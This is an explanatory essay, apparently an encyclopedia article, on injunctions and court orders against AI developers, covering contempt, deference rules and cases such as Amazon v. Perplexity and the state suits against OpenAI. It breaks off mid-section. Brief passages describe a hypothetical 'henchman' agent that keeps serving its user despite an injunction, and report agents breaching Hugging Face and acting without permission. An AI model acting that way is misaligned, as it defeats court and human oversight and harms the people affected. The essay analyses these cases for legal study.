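# Abuse of Court Orders to Freeze or Steer AI Systems

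## Injunctions and what it means for an AI system to defer to them

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, enforced by penalties. Courts have long issued injunctions against people and companies, and litigants now seek them against the companies that build and run AI systems. An injunction works only if it is obeyed, so the more promptly a developer or its system obeys, the more power goes to anyone who can obtain or fake an order.

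Suppose a company sells an AI model that several thousand businesses use for customer service, programming and, in a few hospitals, scheduling appointments. One evening a competitor sues the company for training the model on stolen trade secrets and asks the duty judge for an emergency order. The judge, who has read only the competitor's papers, orders the company that night to stop using the disputed material until a hearing twelve days later. The engineers cannot remove the material from a trained model, so they switch the model off, and by morning the service has stopped for every customer, including those who have no part in the dispute. The claim fails at the hearing, but by then some customers have moved to the competitor.

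*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt machines, describes a real case of such a shutdown. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full service returned only on July 1. The directive was an export-control measure, not a court order, but a court order covering only some users would have raised the same engineering problem.

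### Kinds of order and whom they bind

American federal courts issue injunctions at three stages of a case, and the judge knows more at each stage. A temporary restraining order (TRO) is a short emergency order that lasts until the court can hear a request for a longer one. A judge may grant a TRO ex parte, meaning after hearing only the side that asks for it, if the conditions in Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are met. A preliminary injunction lasts while the case is pending, and the judge grants it after hearing both sides. A permanent injunction comes with the final judgment. For the first two kinds, the claimant normally posts an injunction bond, money that compensates the other side if the order proves wrong. A higher court that doubts an order can suspend it by granting a stay.

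The test for a preliminary injunction comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The claimant must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order serves the public interest. The Court rejected a version of the test that required only a possibility of irreparable harm, calling it too lenient.

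Under Rule 65(d), a judge who grants an injunction must give reasons, state the terms specifically and describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail, without referring the reader to another document. The order binds the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, provided that these people have actual notice of it. For an AI service, this covers the developer, its engineers and a hosting company that knowingly helps the developer evade the order, but not an unrelated firm that runs its own copy of the same model. Perez points out that the party a court can bind may therefore not be the party that holds the file, the data or the model.

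The word "agents" in the rule means people and organizations. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, cannot be an agent in the common-law sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes a compatible view from an engineering perspective, describing these agents as software that the people running it can restrict through the interfaces it uses to reach other programs. An injunction therefore binds the people and companies around an AI system but places no legal duty on the system itself.

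Disobeying a court order is contempt of court. Courts use civil contempt to force compliance or compensate the other side, often through a fine that grows daily, and criminal contempt to punish. They have not settled how far a defendant can exploit an order's wording before committing contempt. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, a court enjoined the US Interior Department's six-month ban on deepwater drilling, and the department withdrew the ban and issued a second one to the same effect. The district court called this contempt, but the court of appeals reversed because the injunction covered only the measure it named. In Apple's dispute with the game company Epic, an injunction required Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but put a warning screen in front of them and charged a commission on the purchases. The court of appeals upheld the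 finding of contempt while narrowing the remedy. Perez reports that the Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to decide whether breaking the "spirit" of an injunction can be contempt when its text does not address the conduct. The answer will matter to AI developers, who could often change a model in a way that satisfies an order's wording but defeats its purpose.

People must usually obey a court order even if it is wrong. In April 1963 the city of Birmingham, Alabama, obtained an ex parte order from a state judge that forbade civil rights leaders to march without a permit. Martin Luther King Jr., Wyatt Tee Walker and others considered the order unconstitutional and marched on Good Friday and Easter Sunday without first asking a court to lift it. The judge sentenced them to five days in jail and fined them $50 each. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) the Supreme Court upheld the punishment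 by five votes to four. The majority held that the marchers had to challenge the order in court before breaking it, but did not find that the order was lawful. Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham*, the Court overturned on constitutional grounds a conviction under the permit ordinance for the Good Friday march, but this did not help the men who had already served time for contempt.

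The collateral bar rule does not protect an order that is "transparently invalid" or that comes from a court that plainly lacked jurisdiction. The majority in *Walker* also left open an exception for people who challenge an order in court and meet only delay. The rule matters most for criminal contempt, because compensation ordered for civil contempt is generally cancelled if a higher court overturns the injunction. The practical advice for a developer that receives a doubtful order is still to comply and appeal, which means the claimant benefits from the order for the first days or weeks even if it is later overturned.

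### Three routes from the court to the system

A court order can reach an AI system through its developer, which complies by retraining the model, adding a filter, restricting access or turning the service off. This route exists today, and the June 2026 directive shows how quickly it can work. However, compliance is hard to verify. Outsiders can hardly confirm, for example, that a company has deleted a model, because copies are quick to make. Perez notes that two recent American orders to delete facial-recognition models rely on the company's own sworn statement that it has done so.

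One of those two orders illustrates the operator route, in which the court binds the business or person that uses the system. In February 2024 a federal court in Pennsylvania entered an agreed order that barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition in its stores for five years and required it to delete models derived from its customers' photographs. A court can bind an individual user in the same way, and the user then has to tell an AI agent to stop. This route works as long as the system accepts the instruction without questioning it.

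On the direct route, the AI system itself reads an order and complies, whatever its developer or user has told it. Until recently this was not technically feasible. The law professors Lemley and Casey wrote in 2019 that "someone will have to translate that injunction, written in legalese, into code". *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) quotes them on a further difficulty, that a penalty deters a robot only if its designers have built the penalty into its calculations. Translating orders into code is now largely unnecessary, because current models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary prose and look up new ones. But no court can hold a program in contempt, and courts have no established channel for serving an order on one. Today the direct route exists only in that a system may act on a document it comes across that looks like an order.

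### The case for deference

Developers, operators and governments will sometimes disagree about whether to correct an AI system, and the system will then have to follow one party's instructions. In June 2026 the government pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. A model that settled such a dispute using its own judgment would have to assess a possible flaw in itself without seeing the evidence. If the flaw were real, that judgment might also need correcting.

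An AI system does not have to decide for itself who is right in a dispute if it or its developer follows a rule of deferring to the court. A court has no product to sell, hears both sides (eventually, if not at first), gives its reasons in public, and can be reversed by a higher court. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress has not enacted such a process for AI, so the general courts remain the venue for these disputes.

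There is also some evidence that stopping AI systems too little has so far been a larger problem than stopping them too much. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about eighty percent of the 1,213 that he kept. For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. The figure supports giving courts an effective means of intervening, but it does not show how often people would misuse it, because the underlying database collects harms caused by AI systems and would seldom include harm from wrongly halting one. Perez also acknowledges that courts depend on a claimant coming forward and that a catastrophe may unfold faster than a judge can act.

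*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest proposal for building legal obedience into AI systems themselves. It calls for AI agents that are loyal to their users but refuse illegal acts even when these would serve the user, and it would impose legal duties on the agents directly. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation, calls this legal actorship without legal personhood, meaning that the agent has duties but not a person's full rights. O'Keefe and colleagues argue most strongly for law-following agents in government, where an agent loyal only to its boss would remove the check that reluctant human officials now provide. They are less certain about what the law should require of private developers before they release a system.

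O'Keefe and colleagues call the opposite type an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only so far as disobedience would hurt its user. An injunction against the user changes little for such an agent, which will go on benefiting the user if it can do so without exposing the user to contempt. The problem gets worse with an agent that acts on what it infers the user wants. When the user, under court order, tells it to stop, the agent infers that the user would rather it continued, and continues. The user can then plead inability to comply, which American courts accept as a defense to contempt, although they are suspicious of an inability that the defendant arranged. Enjoining the user therefore fails with the loyal agents that customers might prefer to buy, and O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the agent itself has to be designed to follow the injunction.

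*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) places this idea in a wider research field. The paper defines legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Systems could comply with the content of the law, borrow lawyers' methods for interpreting unclear rules, or copy legal structures that create trust between people with different interests. The paper treats legal compliance as a lower bound that other safety work has to supplement. It also leaves open whose law applies, which any rule about court orders immediately raises. The options include the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, or where the affected people live. It is also unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

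Both works argue from legitimacy. Law in a democracy is made through a public process, has recognized sources and includes procedures for settling disputes about its meaning, while a company's private list of values has none of these features. The argument is strong for statutes and for judgments that have survived appeal. It applies only partly to an order that one litigant obtained overnight, which no legislature debated and no opponent contested. The authority of such an order depends on the review that is supposed to follow. A system designed to follow "the law" therefore needs a deference rule, which specifies which court orders it or its developer will follow, and when.

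The developers' published rules give only limited guidance on what it means for an AI system to defer to an injunction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the company's authoritative statement of how its models should behave. It gives first priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, and it gives Anthropic the top role in that oversight because current laws and norms make the company responsible for the model. Under it, the model treats text that appears in a conversation or shared file as information to weigh. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks instructions in a chain of command with OpenAI's own rules at the top, tells the model to comply with applicable laws, and gives attached documents no authority by default. Under either set of rules, a court order pasted into a chat has no authority over the model by itself, so the court has to go through the developer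 or the operator.

That arrangement guards against crude forgery but makes the company the gatekeeper. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, objects that Anthropic has put its corporate judgment above everyone else's on questions that belong to legislatures and the public. A duty to obey courts partly answers this objection because it subjects the company to an outside authority.

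### Four aims of abuse, and where hard litigation ends

Someone who misuses a court order against an AI system may want to freeze the system, as in the overnight shutdown above. Even a claimant who is sure to lose can benefit from the freeze until a court lifts the order.

Another aim is to steer the system, leaving it running while dictating what it does. An order might make a chatbot avoid a subject, refuse a kind of request or keep a feature that favors the claimant. Courts already shape products in this much detail for good reasons. In the Epic case, the judge regulated commissions and the placement and formatting of links. Steering an AI model is harder to notice than freezing it, because the service appears to work even though every user's answers may have changed.

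A litigant may also use the court to extract data, such as users' conversations, training material or the model's internal parameters. Orders to preserve or hand over evidence are usually not injunctions, but disobeying them can also be contempt of court. A successful appeal can restart a frozen service, but it cannot undo disclosure once the other side has read the data.

The fourth aim is to block someone else's attempt to correct a system, for example by forbidding the developer to retrain, restrict or retire it. Obeying the court then keeps a faulty system in operation. The litigation between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that used software to collect data from LinkedIn's pages, shows how long such an order can last. After LinkedIn blocked the software, hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, and the court of appeals affirmed it twice. More than five years after the dispute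 began, the district court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on automated collection, and hiQ agreed to a permanent injunction against itself.

hiQ had abused nothing. It had an arguable claim, it put the claim openly before judges who heard both sides, and it wanted the ruling that it asked for. Losing in the end does not turn a lawsuit into an abuse. Neither does hiring expensive lawyers, refusing to settle or asking for an emergency order in a real emergency. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules draws part of the boundary by forbidding court papers filed for an improper purpose, such as harassment or needless delay. Abuse begins where the claimant wants the disruption or the temporary order and has no serious interest in the judgment, or where it gets the order by deceiving the court. Shopping for a favorable judge lies close to the boundary, since the rules often permit it even when its purpose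 is to avoid an impartial hearing.

Under this test, the overnight order in the hypothetical may or may not be an abuse. If the competitor had solid evidence of theft and told the judge that hospitals might lose their appointment books, it litigated hard and lost, but did not abuse the court. If it knew the claim was false, or hid from the judge that the whole service would shut down, it did. The developer receives the same order either way. A filter on deference therefore has to rely mainly on things the recipient can check, such as whether the order is authentic, which court issued it and whether anyone has heard the other side.

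## Court orders sought and won against AI developers

Courts have issued few orders restricting AI systems, most of them narrow. Recent requests have been much broader. By mid-November 2026, a state attorney general and a coalition of nonprofits had each asked a court to stop the development of new models, and neither request had led to a reported ruling.

### Amazon's injunction against Perplexity

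Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for users. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued in federal court in California under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar state law.

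On March 9, 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction that kept Perplexity's agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. The judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the access, whether or not customers had let the agent into their own accounts. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reported the stay on April 2, so the injunction was in force for three and a half weeks at most. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated it and sent the case back.

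The appeals court relied mainly on how the product works. When a user tells the Assistant to buy something, it sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win against Perplexity.

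The court also found that Amazon had not shown enough harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product for a customer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges called this evidence comparatively weak and abstract, and that Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince them. They held that all the equitable factors, including the public interest, weighed against the injunction. In interpreting the statute, they warned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an AI-assisted browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief in the case with the American Civil Liberties Union, welcomed the ruling as a win for users' control and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms.

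Amazon's case against Perplexity is mildly reassuring about the risk of abuse. Amazon had an arguable claim and persuaded one judge, but a stay limited the damage and Perplexity won its appeal within five months. But in the hiQ litigation, the same appeals court left a preliminary injunction in place for years. Perplexity could also afford to appeal at once, while a smaller developer might have dropped the feature.

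The ruling gives developers only limited protection. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether they would rule differently on an agent with more autonomy or one that contacts a website from its developer's own servers. Amazon can still try to enforce its terms of service as a contract.

### One account, a party's own agents and millions of chats

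In April 2026 a San Francisco court issued a much smaller order. A woman suing OpenAI anonymously claimed that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her by producing false clinical reports that described her as dangerous, which he passed to her family, friends and colleagues. She also alleged that OpenAI's automated safety system had deactivated his account in August 2025, and that a human reviewer had judged this a mistake the next day. OpenAI suspended the account on April 8, and she sued a day later.

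At an emergency hearing on April 13, Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order that kept the alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction. He also ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers by April 17 (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

Locking the account barely affected OpenAI, because the company had already suspended it and no other customer lost access. The order had a greater effect on the account holder, whose conversations had to be given to the other side's lawyers within four days. The judge had strong grounds for acting quickly if the allegations were true, but no later ruling could have undone the disclosure.

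Three months later a federal magistrate judge in California considered what a TRO requires of someone who runs AI agents. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, had accused a former employee, Benjamin Brown, of using its trade secrets to build a competing company. It obtained a TRO that barred him from using its information or any bots or AI agents "developed, trained, or prompted" with it. Brown admitted his agents had continued to use the information. He said he had told them to "Stop working" and to disable all scheduled jobs, and that only a background process remained.

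The court rejected this defense. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), a law firm's account of the July 28 decision, reports that the magistrate judge found a violation of the TRO. Brown had a duty not to use the agents, and the distinction he drew between their conduct and his own "rings hollow". He also argued that he was a layman, but nothing in the record suggested he had asked a technical expert whether his way of complying would work.

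This decision is consistent with the Ninth Circuit's a week later. In both cases the judges attributed an agent's actions to the person who had set it to work, and did not treat the program as having duties of its own. The Capconvert ruling helps honest claimants because a defendant cannot escape an injunction by typing "stop" and not checking whether the agent stopped. It also makes broadly worded emergency orders more powerful, because a company that cannot tell which of its agents has touched the disputed data has good reason to switch them all off, including those the judge never meant to stop.

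In the *New York Times*'s 2023 copyright suit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on May 13, 2025 to preserve as evidence all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as customers who used the models through OpenAI's API, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would retain nothing. Enterprise and Edu accounts were exempt.

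OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein left it in place in June. OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from certain accounts the news organizations had identified.

The publishers had an ordinary reason for their request, since deleted chats might have shown users obtaining their articles through ChatGPT. Judges routinely grant such orders without applying the four-part test for a preliminary injunction. That test would have required the court to weigh the public interest, which mattered here because most of the people affected were not parties to the case. The order required OpenAI to store the data, not publish it, but it still shows that a dispute over newspaper articles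 can change how a developer treats users' private conversations worldwide.

### Requests to stop development

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In the announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the attorney general's office accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of hiding serious risks and marketing a dangerous product to children. The complaint's ten counts are all under Florida law and include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

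The parties first fought over which court should hear the case. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, arguing that one count depended on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Florida called the move "preposterous" and accused the company of seeking delay. The federal judge sent the case back for lack of jurisdiction about ten weeks after the move, as Mealey's reported on September 10 in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

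On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* and WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) both itemize the relief. The state wants the court to forbid OpenAI from:

- developing new AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval;
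- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
- collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent and robust age verification;
- marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate (the company would also have to warn users of the risks each time they log in);
- letting ChatGPT present itself as having emotions, consciousness or the capacity to think, including by using the first person;
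- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

The first item would freeze OpenAI's development, and the last two would steer the product. The items also differ in reach. OpenAI could try to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT without changing the service in Ohio, but it does not train a separate model for each state, so a county court order that stopped the training of new models would affect users worldwide.

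Uthmeier argues that the state does not have to prove irreparable harm. On his reading of Florida law, a claimant enforcing the state's police powers under a statute that expressly provides for injunctions need only show a substantial likelihood of success. He says that Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act is such a statute. If the court agrees, the state will not have to prove one of the factors that defeated Amazon's injunction. It would still have to connect the remedy to the violation, which is easy for an order against the marketing claims but harder for an order halting development, because nobody in Florida has yet been deceived by a model that is still in training.

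The state answers that the danger comes from development itself. Its motion cites incidents including the July 2026 breach of the software-hosting company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, an attack on the RubyGems coding service and attempts to hack US government websites (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state also argues that AI executives "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier cites Altman, who told the United Nations Security Council five days before the filing that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that the models would stay under human control.

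OpenAI replied that it had already paused the training of its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* adds that the company offered to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry. Both sides thus agreed, for the moment, that some training should stop, but OpenAI reserved the decision to resume for itself, whereas Florida wanted independent outsiders to approve new models and a court to enforce the requirement. The pause helps OpenAI's argument by making an emergency order look less urgent, but it also helps Florida's by showing that the company can stop without collapsing. Late in October, the Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned the request but no ruling on it.

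In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* calls the suits coordinated and summarizes their shared allegation that the company failed to protect vulnerable users such as children and the elderly. The states are suing under their own consumer protection laws, so the remedies vary. According to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*, they want financial penalties, clear disclosure of risks and an end to practices they consider deceptive. OpenAI had not answered Engadget's request for comment by publication. Filing in eight places gives the states eight chances at a favorable ruling, though each has an obvious reason to sue in its own courts.

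Arkansas is among the states that go further, asking its court to halt "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented". Testing can be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But developers also need tests to find out whether a safeguard works. An order in those words could stop the experiments needed to satisfy it, unless the judge added an exception for safety testing.

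The broadest request came on November 12, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen. In their announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), they say they want to freeze the development of increasingly advanced models that can escape human control. According to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, the injunction they seek would stop the companies from developing and deploying certain cutting-edge models and prohibit further work on AI built to improve itself continuously without human oversight.

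The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law to challenge business practices that they say endanger health, safety and property. Their lawyer, former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, also argues that the companies are causing a public nuisance by knowingly developing systems that pose catastrophic risk, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. Like Florida's motion, the complaint cites agents that acted without permission and executives who admitted that they do not fully understand their models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the companies did not immediately respond.

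Even a sympathetic judge would have trouble writing such an order. In March 2025 a federal court denied music publishers a preliminary injunction that would have stopped Anthropic from training future models on their song lyrics. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* quotes the judge's worry about the "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding scope" of the works involved, which made her doubt that she could enforce or manage the order. Publishers can at least list their songs, but there is no agreed measure of when a model is under control or which safeguards are adequate. Florida's requirement of outside approval is easier to check, but someone would have to choose the reviewers and tell them what to look for.

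None of this makes the suits abusive. The claimants filed openly and want the orders they ask for, and much of their evidence consists of the developers' own warnings. If those warnings are right, waiting for a final judgment could do far more harm than a mistaken pause. The suits also show how much a single injunction could do, and a dishonest litigant might seek one for that reason.

### Developers as claimants

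AI companies also seek injunctions. In May 2026, Minnesota enacted a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to turn a real person's picture into a sexual image. Companies that violate the ban face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. Three days before the law took effect on August 1, xAI, the Elon Musk company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block it, arguing that it violates the First Amendment.

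The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* reports that District Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction in September, finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to ask for emergency relief. On appeal, xAI disputed the delay and said that its image generator, Grok Imagine, had "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people. Minnesota replied that it had adopted the law because of the amount of child sexual abuse material such products generate.

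On October 2 the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court granted xAI an injunction that suspends enforcement while the appeal is pending. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the one-sentence order gives no reasons. Appeals courts often decide urgent motions this way, and xAI's constitutional claim may be sound. But the argument for deferring to courts rests partly on courts giving public reasons, and here the only published reasons came from the judge who had ruled against xAI. Minnesota cannot tell from the order whether the appeals court rejected his findings on harm or delay, or his view of the law.

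The Minnesota case is also unusual because the developer obtained the order, which stopped a legislature's attempt to restrict what AI systems may do. Usually, a litigant sues a developer and the injunction stops an AI system. A deference rule designed only to protect developers from hostile claimants would overlook orders that developers obtain themselves.

### How often courts stop AI systems

Individual lawsuits cannot show how common such orders are. The best available count comes from Perez, who, as the previous section noted, found that about 80 percent of harmful incidents involved no stop. He took his cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version he used held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently code the other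 1,400. After he removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

For each incident, the models recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system while it was doing harm. They chose the same answer in about 80 percent of cases. That figure somewhat overstates their reliability, because the answer for most incidents was "no stop" and two coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46, although Perez notes that it tends to understate agreement when one answer dominates. He resolved the disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly for their difficulty, and changed the answers in five.

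The result was 972 incidents with no stop and 241 with one:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| Order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Courts therefore stopped the system in 3.4 percent of the incidents. Of the 41 cases, 28 rested on public law, including one in which a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Only 13 rested on private law, under which a competitor or an aggrieved customer would usually sue. In one of those, an Italian court ruled in 2020 that the delivery company Deliveroo had to change its algorithm for ranking riders because it discriminated unlawfully.

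These numbers make it hard to argue that courts already shut down AI systems often. They do not measure abuse, because the database seldom records wrongful stops. They also leave out orders that came after the harm was complete, which are not stops under Perez's rules. The data end before the requests to halt development, so they cover a period when few people had tried to use courts this way.

Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that the courts' main weakness is slowness. He cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies, few of which have settled anything. By May 2026, the *New York Times* case had produced more than 1,300 docket entries and was still far from a decision in the trial court. The industry grew while the lawyers in that case argued over logs and depositions. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for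 example, rose from $4 billion to nearly $20 billion in about nine months.

Wilf-Townsend thinks the delay also affects the outcome, because judges become less willing to rule that a technology was unlawful from the start as more money and business depend on it. He points to *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which settled for $1.5 billion after the judge found a basis for liability in the piracy of books but avoided concluding that training on copyrighted text is itself illegal. He would rather see regulators write rules and independent auditors check compliance, and he urges judges to move faster.

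If he is right, attempts to cripple a large AI developer through the courts will usually fail, because judges will hesitate to stop a product on which much of the economy relies, and the developer can wait out the litigation. This is a good reason to doubt the more dramatic predictions of abuse. The argument is strongest for final judgments against big companies and weaker for a start-up that cannot pay for years of litigation.

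It also applies poorly to interim orders. Wilf-Townsend himself calls the preliminary injunction a fast form of relief and gives the example of Anthropic, which won one against the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Had the court refused, he writes, the company would have suffered "a sustained wound" while the case continued. A developer subject to such an order can be harmed in the same way, because a slower final judgment lets the temporary order stay in effect longer. Amazon got its injunction against Perplexity in about four months, and the woman in San Francisco got her order in less than one business day, according to her lawyer.

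## Emergency orders made before the other side is heard

The fastest way to stop an AI service through the courts is an ex parte temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant after reading only the claimant's papers. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(b) sets conditions meant to keep such orders rare, but how well those conditions work depends on how strictly judges apply them.

### The steps under Rule 65(b)

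The competitor that accuses an AI company of training its model on stolen trade secrets must first give the judge specific facts under oath, in an affidavit or a verified complaint. The facts must clearly show that the competitor will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the AI company can respond. Lost sales would rarely qualify, because the AI company could pay for them later. The competitor might meet the standard if an engineer swears that the AI company will publish the model the next morning and that the secrets can be recovered from it.

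The competitor's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to notify the company and the reasons the court should not require notice. Usually the lawyer says either that there is no time to reach the company or that a warning would let it hide money or destroy evidence. *A SAD Scheme of Abusive Intellectual Property Litigation* (Goldman, 2023) points out that the rule does not require the lawyer to give notice, even when that would be easy.

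A judge who grants the order must describe the harm and explain why it is irreparable and why the other side received no notice. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it once for good cause or the restrained party agrees to a longer period. Under the rule's text in CounselStack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the hearing on a preliminary injunction takes priority over almost everything else on the judge's calendar. If the claimant does not pursue its request at the hearing, the court must dissolve the order. The restrained party can ask the judge to dissolve or change the order on two days' notice, but it usually cannot appeal, because appeals courts generally have no jurisdiction over temporary restraining orders.

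In *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters* (1974), the Supreme Court said these orders should only preserve the status quo until the court can hold a hearing. An order to switch off a running AI service changes the status quo, so on this reasoning it should be especially hard to get.

### Without-notice orders in England

English courts grant similar orders "without notice" under Part 25 of the Civil Procedure Rules, and they too require a good reason for not warning the other side. They put more responsibility on the applicant, who owes the court a duty of full and frank disclosure. The applicant must make proper inquiries and tell the judge about the facts and arguments that the absent party would have raised. Lawyers usually trace this duty to a 1917 tax case brought by the Princess de Polignac. If the applicant withheld something important, the judge can discharge the order even if full disclosure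 would have led to the same result, but may then grant a new one.

Under the American Bar Association's model ethics rules, a lawyer in an ex parte proceeding must also disclose all material facts, including unfavorable ones. A lawyer who breaks this rule risks professional discipline, but American courts have no equally settled practice of revoking the client's order.

An applicant in an English court normally also gives an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to compensate the other side if the court later decides that the applicant should. The promise usually has no upper limit, and the judge can require a bank guarantee to back it. In the standard form of order for freezing someone's assets, the promise also covers third parties who lose money because of the order.

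Both English safeguards depend on someone later coming to court to reveal the omission or claim the loss. Public authorities also largely avoid the financial risk, because the UK Supreme Court held in *Financial Services Authority v. Sinaloa Gold* (2013) that a regulator enforcing the law does not normally have to give the undertaking.

### Weighing the cost of a mistake

Before trial, a judge may be wrong whichever way she rules. The law professor John Leubsdorf argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978 that she should therefore choose the course that risks the least irreparable harm. Judge Richard Posner turned this into an inequality in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. The court should grant the injunction if

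P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the claimant's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the court refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it.

The numbers below are invented. The first column shows what a judge might conclude from the competitor's papers alone. The second shows what she might conclude after hearing the AI company and its customers, whose losses she adds to Hd.

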